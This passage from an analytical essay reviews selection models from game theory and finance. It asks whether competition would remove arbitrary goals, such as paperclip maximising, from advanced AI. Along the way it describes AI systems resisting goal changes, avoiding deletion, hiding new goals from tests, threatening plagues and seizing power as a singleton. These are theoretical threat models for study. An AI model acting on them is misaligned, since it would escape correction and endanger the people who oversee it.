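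The same reasoning applies to almost every game in which agents can adjust their actions smoothly. Near an agent's best action, its payoff is almost flat, so halving a small distortion cuts the direct loss to about a quarter but only halves the effect on the rival's behaviour. With a small enough distortion in the right direction, the agent therefore gains more from the rival's response than it loses directly. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that selection will not in general produce agents that simply maximise their payoffs.

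The theorem shows that some degree of almost any distortion is beneficial, but an agent that ignored profit altogether could still lose. The argument about small adjustments also doesn't apply to games with only a few possible actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The advantage also depends on the rival knowing about the distortion. If firms can see each other's dispositions in only half of their encounters, the stable overconfidence falls from 5.3 to 2.6, and if they never can, it falls to zero. Heifetz and colleagues also consider firms that can fake their disposition at some cost. Those firms end up overconfident, and they appear more overconfident than they are. If faking were free, rivals would ignore appearances and the advantage would disappear.

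This result could be weaker or stronger for software agents. A developer might show rivals an overconfident agent and then edit it before it acts, with almost no effort. But a rival that obtained a copy could run it thousands of times and learn how it responds, which would make its disposition more visible than any person's.

### Fixed commitments and the cost of complexity

These models usually assume that agents respond in the best way to each other's preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that an agent might instead commit to one action regardless of what the other agent wants. A rival then gains nothing from being visibly aggressive, because the committed agent won't give way.

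The analysis starts from an earlier result about agents that give some weight to each other's payoffs. The stable weight is κ/(2 − κ), where κ measures how much one agent's action helps the other (if positive) or harms it (if negative). When κ is 0.5, selection favours altruists who value the other's payoff a third as much as their own. When κ is −1, it favours spiteful agents who would give up one unit of payoff to take more than three from the other.

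Once agents can commit to fixed rules, altruistic and spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable strategy. If working out the best response is also penalised more than following a fixed rule, selection in a single game favours the fixed rule and removes both altruism and spite. But agents that play many games need a separate rule for each, whereas a single preference can guide them in every game. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, a large enough penalty on rules specific to one game brought altruistic or spiteful preferences back.

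This suggests that a general goal helps an agent most when its work is varied. For software, the disadvantage of using many specific rules instead may be small, because storing another rule takes very little memory. An editor can also add a rule directly, so the agent doesn't have to learn it.

### Partly moral preferences

Cooperation can evolve even when agents cannot see each other's preferences, if they meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is zero if agents meet at random and one if rare newcomers meet only each other. The index is one half for siblings, because a rare trait that one sibling inherited from a parent has a one-half chance of being in the other.

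Alger and Weibull consider an agent that maximises

(1 − κ) × its payoff given what the other does + κ × its payoff if both did the same as it does

They call κ the degree of morality. This κ is different from the one in the previous model. A selfish agent has κ = 0. An agent with κ = 1 chooses the action that would be best if everyone took it, an idea they take from Kant. Unlike an altruist, such an agent ignores what the other actually does.

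Their main result is that selection favours a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity. The prisoner's dilemma above uses payoffs from their own illustration:

| Index of assortativity | Stable chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4.56 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 5.00 |

In the middle row, the residents all cooperate two thirds of the time and earn 4.56 on average. A rare defector meets a resident half the time, earning 5.67 on average, and another defector the other half, earning 3, so it averages 4.33. A rare agent that always cooperates earns 4 against residents and 5 against its own kind, so it averages 4.50. Both the more selfish and the more generous newcomer earn less than the residents, so they die out.

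Selection can't remove a newcomer that behaves exactly like the residents, whatever its goals. Alger and Weibull exclude such types from their stability result. The same limit applied to the three bug-fixing agents that had different final goals but equal scores.

If a software agent deals mainly with copies of itself, the index may be close to one, and the model predicts a lot of cooperation. But the model includes only the agents' payoffs, so copies could cooperate at the expense of people outside the game. Editing can also make related agents behave differently. If someone changes one copy to defect and it keeps meeting unedited copies, it earns 7 each time.

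### Selection by markets

Economists have long used selection to defend the assumption that firms and investors behave rationally. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive by making a profit, however they arrive at their decisions. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that natural selection among firms makes it reasonable to assume that they maximise profits.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note that Alchian made the weaker claim that the most profitable of the existing firms wins, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody is trying hard. If no firm maximises profits, selection can't produce one that does. They also report Dutta and Radner's result that, when profits are partly random, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends eventually goes bankrupt after a run of losses because it pays out too much to build large reserves, while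 more cautious firms can last indefinitely.

For investors, the conjecture holds under stricter conditions. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome. If the total available to consume in such a market stays within limits, only the traders' beliefs and patience determine who survives.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works out a simple case. Traders bet repeatedly on whether A or B will happen, and each divides her stake according to how likely she thinks each outcome is. The price of a bet on A is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. After each round,

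new share of wealth = old share × probability the trader gave to what happened ÷ price

This has the same form as the first equation in this section, with accuracy in place of fitness. The result comes from the trading itself, not from assuming the replicator equation, which Blume and Easley consider at best a simple special case for social learning in markets (*Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008).

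Suppose A happens 60 per cent of the time. One trader knows this, and another thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 1.2 when A happens and by 0.8 when it doesn't. This ratio has an average growth rate of about 2 per cent per round, so if the two start with equal wealth, the mistaken trader typically has a millionth of the other's after about 690 rounds. If nobody has the right belief, the trader whose belief is closest to it ends up with almost all the wealth, and prices stay wrong.

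Patience can make up for mistakes. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor measures how much a trader values consumption next round compared with consumption now, and in this example it is also the fraction of wealth she reinvests. A trader whose index is lower than another's eventually consumes almost nothing. If the accurate trader reinvests 95 per cent and the mistaken one 98 per cent, the mistaken trader gains about 1 per cent per round until she holds nearly all the wealth and the price settles at her wrong belief.

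Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index. A cautious trader and a bold one choose different portfolios, but if they have the same beliefs and patience, neither drives the other out. The model also has only one good, and how a trader uses what she buys doesn't affect her wealth. Selection therefore acts on how accurately she predicts and how much she saves, but not on what she is saving for.

The conjecture can fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't bet on every outcome separately. Suppose some traders are far too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. Rational traders may respond by saving less and consuming more now. That is the right decision given what they want, but their wealth shrinks and the optimists outlast them. Attitudes to risk can also affect survival in these markets. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that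 selection for correct beliefs can fail if total consumption grows too quickly, or if traders with worse beliefs tend to be more patient.

People can also limit this kind of selection deliberately. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, point out that traders with wrong beliefs agree to bets they would refuse if their beliefs were correct. Restricting trade can therefore leave people better off, as measured by the true probabilities, though whether it does depends on what those probabilities are.

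The market models assume a fixed set of traders who live on what they own. A software agent could spread without getting rich, because customers may copy it for other reasons, and an owner can fund a losing agent with outside money. The models in *The Market Organism* also leave out learning. If an agent is losing money because it predicts badly, its owner can replace its forecasts, so competition would remove the agent's bad beliefs but not its goals.

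## Whether goals that would lose under selection can be ruled out for advanced AI

Even a goal that reduces its holders' fitness only slightly can become extremely rare if selection lasts long enough. Some writers use this kind of reasoning to argue that advanced AI won't end up with pointless goals, because systems with more useful goals would outcompete any that had them. Their usual example of a pointless goal is making as many paperclips as possible.

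### A claim about possible minds

Philosophers use the paperclip example to illustrate the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines this as the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

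Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan well. Similarly, even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be an excellent planner and lack the ability to understand them. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

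Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. When he discusses likely goals, he already takes selection into account. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these. He also thinks an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

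*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a weak version of the thesis, in which almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong version, in which almost any pairing is possible in every environment. Selection can provide evidence against only the strong version, because a goal that loses to competitors can still survive where there are none.

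### The argument for exclusion

The argument from selection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI systems have different final goals, and later systems inherit goals from earlier ones.
2. Some goals make their holders less successful at surviving, gaining resources or being copied.
3. Competition between holders of different goals lasts long enough for the less successful goals to die out.
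4. Therefore advanced AI will not have those goals in the long run.

Extreme cases make ruling out goals that would lose under selection seem plausible. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) observes that a species that aimed at its own extinction is possible but would be unlikely to evolve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. However, this reasoning is about evolved intelligence. Developers train language models mostly by gradient descent on text, and a model can learn from text without needing food or safety.

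The philosopher Nick Land gives the most ambitious version of the argument. It starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Land thinks these means are the only ends that last. In his view, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something useful as a means. He considers intelligence the most useful means because it improves all the others, so he expects an AI that keeps improving its own intelligence to outcompete any AI held back by another goal.

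The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends a similar view. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, and calls this "logical orthogonality". The essay's target is "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such goals remain plausible after realistic training, self-modification and competition. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have to do several things to win:

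- learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changed
- go on valuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
- defend itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

Any AI that wins under selection has to learn science and strategy, so having to learn them doesn't put an AI with the goal of making paperclips at a relative disadvantage. The extra work specific to a narrow goal is translating between the AI's understanding of the world and an everyday idea like bent wire. The essay gives no estimate of how much work this takes.

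Its author says the view would lose support if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, if self-modifying systems protected arbitrary goals they had inherited, or if reflection didn't tend to unsettle narrow goals. The author also says the selection argument would be wrong if, in complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't settle the matter, because its agents couldn't change the language model's parameters.

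### Goals that change as an agent learns

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who writes about Land's work, defends a weaker position called the obliqueness thesis. She rejects both the idea that goals are independent of intelligence and the idea that all goals converge as intelligence increases. In her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that stay fixed.

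One of her reasons is that agents express goals in terms of what they think exists. Suppose someone wants to protect the life force in every living thing, then learns from biology that it doesn't exist. Correcting that belief leaves them to work out what to protect instead. A machine that valued paperclips could face a similar problem if its theory of physics no longer divided the world into objects.

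*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) offers a way to compare these positions. It treats an AI's final goal as a point that moves as the AI revises it, and the positions differ on where that point can stop. Under orthogonality, it can stop almost anywhere. If an objective morality guides every sufficiently intelligent agent, it can stop in only one place. There could also be an intermediate number of stopping places, in which case designers would have to start the AI near a good one. Land's view also has a single stopping place, but it is the pursuit of intelligence instead of morality. Taylor's view allows for many stopping places, but not for every goal to be one.

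Taylor's argument makes it harder to predict what an AI will want after it has learned a great deal, but it doesn't show that competition will remove any particular goal. Learning could change an AI's goal even if the AI never met a rival, and an AI that lost to a rival could still have its original goal.

### Protecting a goal from change

Agents also have a reason to resist such changes. An agent that wants paperclips will probably produce more of them if it still wants them next year. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and expects a wide range of agents to have it. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would give him a desire to murder. He turns it down, since he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

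In Land's version of the example, Gandhi is offered a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may alter his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. If he refuses, he could fall behind rivals who accept, so protecting a goal can be a competitive disadvantage. Unlike Gandhi, an AI could make the change in a copy of itself, test the copy and keep the original. But a copy that knew about the test might hide its new goals.

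A goal is easy to protect from copying errors, which threaten it less than retraining does. A computer can store three copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage, the chance that two or more are damaged is about three in a trillion. Exact copying preserves a neural network's goal even if nobody can find where the network stores it.

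Goal protection makes inheritance more reliable, so a rival with a better goal can still drive out an agent that guards a worse one. But it also prevents new goals from arising, which weakens the premise about variation and inheritance. If all the powerful systems are exact copies of one model, none of them has a better goal for selection to favour.

Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might change its own final goal. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others verify this so that they would trust it. It might also drop a part of its goal that takes a lot of storage or computing and is unlikely ever to matter. The pressure to save these resources favours simple goals, such as making paperclips.

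### Competing first and spending later

The best reply to the premise that some goals reduce success is that a patient agent can postpone acting on its goal. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Shulman imagines two civilisations that begin colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Locusts' advantage would be small, because the Eudaimonians could expand first and create the happy lives behind the frontier.

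Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the idea more generally. Suppose AI systems with unwanted goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. For any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one, making the same investments and keeping the proceeds for their own purposes. If people formed 99 such groups, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving people with 99 per cent of the influence.

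Christiano was arguing that human values could survive selection, but his reasoning also applies to the goal of making paperclips. A paperclip maximiser can do science, build computers and defend itself exactly as a rival would, and make its paperclips at the end. Likewise, in the market models, what traders were saving for did not affect which of them selection favoured. Translating the paperclip concept also becomes a small burden if the AI rarely has to consult it before the end.

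Delaying a goal to build up resources helps an agent compete only if the goal allows delay. An agent that wants paperclips today will spend resources that its rivals reinvest. If a more patient paperclip maximiser never becomes secure enough to spend, its goal will survive but it will make very few paperclips. It will always behave like an agent that wants only to grow, so selection will not favour either one over the other.

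### Where strategy-stealing fails

Christiano lists eleven ways people might be unable to copy an AI's strategy, and he considers the alignment problem the most important. If every capable AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

Several other failures come from human weaknesses. An AI that doesn't need living people can threaten to release a plague. An AI that is supposed to do "whatever Paul wants" is vulnerable to anyone who can change what Paul wants. Some simple ideologies may spread more easily by persuasion than complicated values do.

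Threats can also give a minority more than its share. The holder of 1 per cent of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half, and the majority can't gain anything by copying the threat. An agent that doesn't mind destroying the world can take risks that others can't. If goals are simple and explicit, their holders may find it easier than people would to combine them into a single compromise.

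People also want things other than influence over the distant future. Christiano supposes that the AI devotes all its resources to that influence while people devote a tenth of theirs. If the AI has 1 per cent of the resources, people contribute 9.9 units for every 1 it contributes, so it gets about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano sees this as mostly a one-time advantage, which the majority could reduce by taxing savers.

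Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that AI systems which respect their users' short-term preferences could keep up, since they would also respect their users' mistakes. Christiano answered that those preferences can include gaining resources and staying in control of them, and that the AI could work out how to do this better than the user could.

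Most of these failures are a bigger problem for human values than for the goal of making paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has no vulnerable bodies to protect, no objection to threats and no need to enjoy itself in the meantime. If selection removes goals that put an agent at a disadvantage, it may remove human values before it removes the paperclip goal, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

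### Whether humane values have a competitive cost

In a July 2025 talk (*Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would lose even if the alignment problem were solved. He accepts that machines will eventually outperform people at almost all kinds of work. But highly competitive AI systems could in principle still work for human values, just as a guard who is stronger than the family he works for will still protect their children.

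Carlsmith separates two ways in which competition can destroy what people care about. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides may end up worse off than if neither had armed, so each has a reason to agree to limits. In the second, an agent wants the destructive behaviour for its own sake, so no such agreement is possible with it. His example is again a locust-like agent, which burns resources as fast as it can. Unlike the locust, a paperclip maximiser has a reason to hold back, because it would rather turn a galaxy into paperclips than burn it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster.

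A small difference in speed can greatly affect how much territory a civilisation gets. Suppose two civilisations start expanding in all directions at the same time, and each keeps every system it reaches first. If one travels 1 per cent faster, the slower one will be confined to a sphere about 100 times as wide as the distance between their starting points. If they start 4 light-years apart, the sphere would be about 400 light-years wide, a tiny part of the galaxy. With an advantage of one part in a million, it would be about 4 million light-years wide.

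The speed of light limits the possible advantage, because nothing can travel more than about 0.1 per cent faster than a probe moving at 99.9 per cent of that speed. But between close neighbours, even 0.1 per cent would leave the slower side with only 4,000 light-years. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on whether a civilisation can match the locusts' speed with a small part of its resources. If burning the rest always adds a little more speed, a patient civilisation can't keep up with the locusts.

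A commenter on the talk estimated that there is roughly an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Easy defence would protect star systems that people had already settled, but in the calculation above, the faster side still gets most of the unclaimed ones even with perfect defence. Other commenters pointed out that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how such conflicts would go.

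Good values might also put an agent at a disadvantage more directly. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that a humane agent wouldn't accept. An agent that stops to consider whether it is making a moral mistake may lose to one that doesn't, and an agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values needn't spend resources checking them.

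When an audience member asked whether such failures would favour bad values in general, Carlsmith admitted he had chosen the rivals to suit the argument. A bad agent might have its own scruples or need to protect something fragile. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The earlier models of cooperation support that caution, since selection in them sometimes favoured the cooperative agents.

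### Ending the competition

Competition may end before it removes a goal that would lose under selection. A singleton, an agent or body powerful enough to prevent any rival from competing with it, could keep whatever goal it had when it won. It could be a dominant AI or a democratic world government. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom feared that unrestricted evolution might eliminate everything people value. He proposed a singleton as a remedy, arguing that a globally coordinated policy might be the only way to prevent this.

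*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this the strongest objection to the selection argument. It answers that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict, so it could never stop developing its intelligence. It also argues that the objection is contradictory, because it requires an AI that is reflective enough to conquer everyone yet never notices that its goal was an accident of training.

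An AI can meet the need for intelligence without changing its goal. A singleton that wants paperclips has a reason to become better at repair and defence, because failure would mean fewer paperclips. It can also keep its goal while knowing where that goal came from, just as most people know that evolution gave them their love for their children and few consider that a reason to stop loving them.

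Descendants are a more serious difficulty, because if a singleton governs many agents that can change and reproduce, selection can act among them. The singleton would have to detect agents that had begun to pursue their own growth and stop them before they became too strong. Exact copying makes this task easier than it would be for a biological government, but the task becomes harder if the agents must learn independently in distant places.

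Physical limits could also end the race for territory. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so colonists can get only to those within a few billion light-years. Once owners have claimed all of these and can defend them, being better at spreading no longer brings new territory. Selection could continue inside each territory, but how much would depend on how its owner ran it.

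People might want to restrict competition for Bostrom's reasons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require restricting competition from at least locust-like agents, for instance by forbidding anyone to create them. But this also frightens him, because a body with enough control to prevent such agents could become totalitarian, stop useful experiments or lock in its own mistakes.

An AI with a losing goal can also do damage before selection eliminates the goal. Selection would be little help if, in the first few generations, such an AI used a pandemic to remove its rivals or became a singleton.

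### Simple and fast replicators

Another difficulty for Land's version is that competition might not favour intelligence even if it continued indefinitely. A commenter on the April 2026 essay gave the example of ants, which are very successful because they fit their environments so well. Small programs could copy themselves easily and take useful mechanisms from their competitors, so many simple, varied programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with people to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

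Both points can hold in different conditions. Thinking takes energy and time, so it is an advantage only if it brings in more than it uses. Human intelligence has brought in much more, because it opened up new sources of energy. If there were nothing more to discover, an agent that already had the best methods and spent less on thinking could do better than one that kept looking for new methods. Carlsmith accepts that viruses kill people without intelligence, but expects locusts to need it if they have to fight intelligent opponents or solve new problems.

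A simple model shows why selection might not favour love of intelligence for its own sake. Suppose an agent's growth is proportional to the share of resources it spends on thinking multiplied by the share it spends on acting. An agent that spends half on each does best, with 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An agent that enjoys thinking and spends 60 per cent on it gets 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so it grows 4 per cent less per round. If both start with equal resources, the agent that enjoys thinking will have about a millionth of the other's after roughly 340 rounds.

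The best share to devote to thinking would be different in a more realistic model, but exceeding it would still be wasteful. Selection favours intelligence only up to the point where more of it stops helping an agent compete. An agent that treats thinking as a means can adjust how much it does when conditions change, while an agent that values thinking above everything else can't. Land may be right that means can turn into ends, but that change can put an agent at a disadvantage.

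### The goals that selection removes

Indifference to its own survival is the clearest candidate for a goal we can rule out in an advanced AI. An agent that doesn't care whether it or any copy of it survives, and has no long-term goal that would give it a reason to survive, won't try to avoid deletion. Agents that do try should replace it under open competition.

Even this exclusion has limits. Only the goal has to continue, not any particular agent. Worker bees die defending their hives, and a program could accept deletion if this helped other copies spread. An agent that wants to end all life also has a reason to survive until it has finished. People who prefer systems that accept being switched off can keep copying them.

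| Goal or disposition | Effect of open competition | What could preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to whether any copy continues, with no long-term goal | Excluded | People or a singleton that keep copying it |
| Wanting results now, at the expense of growth | Rarer, and sooner if it spends more | Frequent new copies with the same goal |
| Refusing to lie, threaten or cause suffering | Rarer where those methods pay | Enforcement, or partners who can recognise it |
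| Thinking for its own sake | Rarer if it thinks more than pays | Spare resources |
| Paperclips or human happiness in the distant future | Little effect while it waits | Patience and secure resources |
| Growth for its own sake | Favoured where waste buys speed | Needs no protection |

The argument therefore gives no good reason to rule out a patient paperclip maximiser. It is stronger against goals that require constant use of resources or forbid effective methods, but selection usually makes these goals rarer rather than eliminating them, since retraining or luck can preserve a goal that is a disadvantage.

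Ruling out a goal also wouldn't make the remaining ones good for people. Selection under open competition rewards holding on to resources and spreading, and people need many of the same resources. An AI that pursued its own growth could have as little use for people as one that made paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes the same point and doesn't present peaceful coexistence as likely.

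Land welcomes a future that belongs to intelligence, whether or not people are part of it. Carlsmith is less sure what a world of locusts would contain. Its inhabitants would probably have to build spacecraft and solve hard problems, and many of them might be conscious if any sufficiently reflective mind is. Love and care for the weak seem less likely to survive, because an agent can cooperate with useful partners without caring about anyone else. Carlsmith suggests that people might see such a world as they see nature today, which some regard as a mixture of good and bad and others don't like at all.
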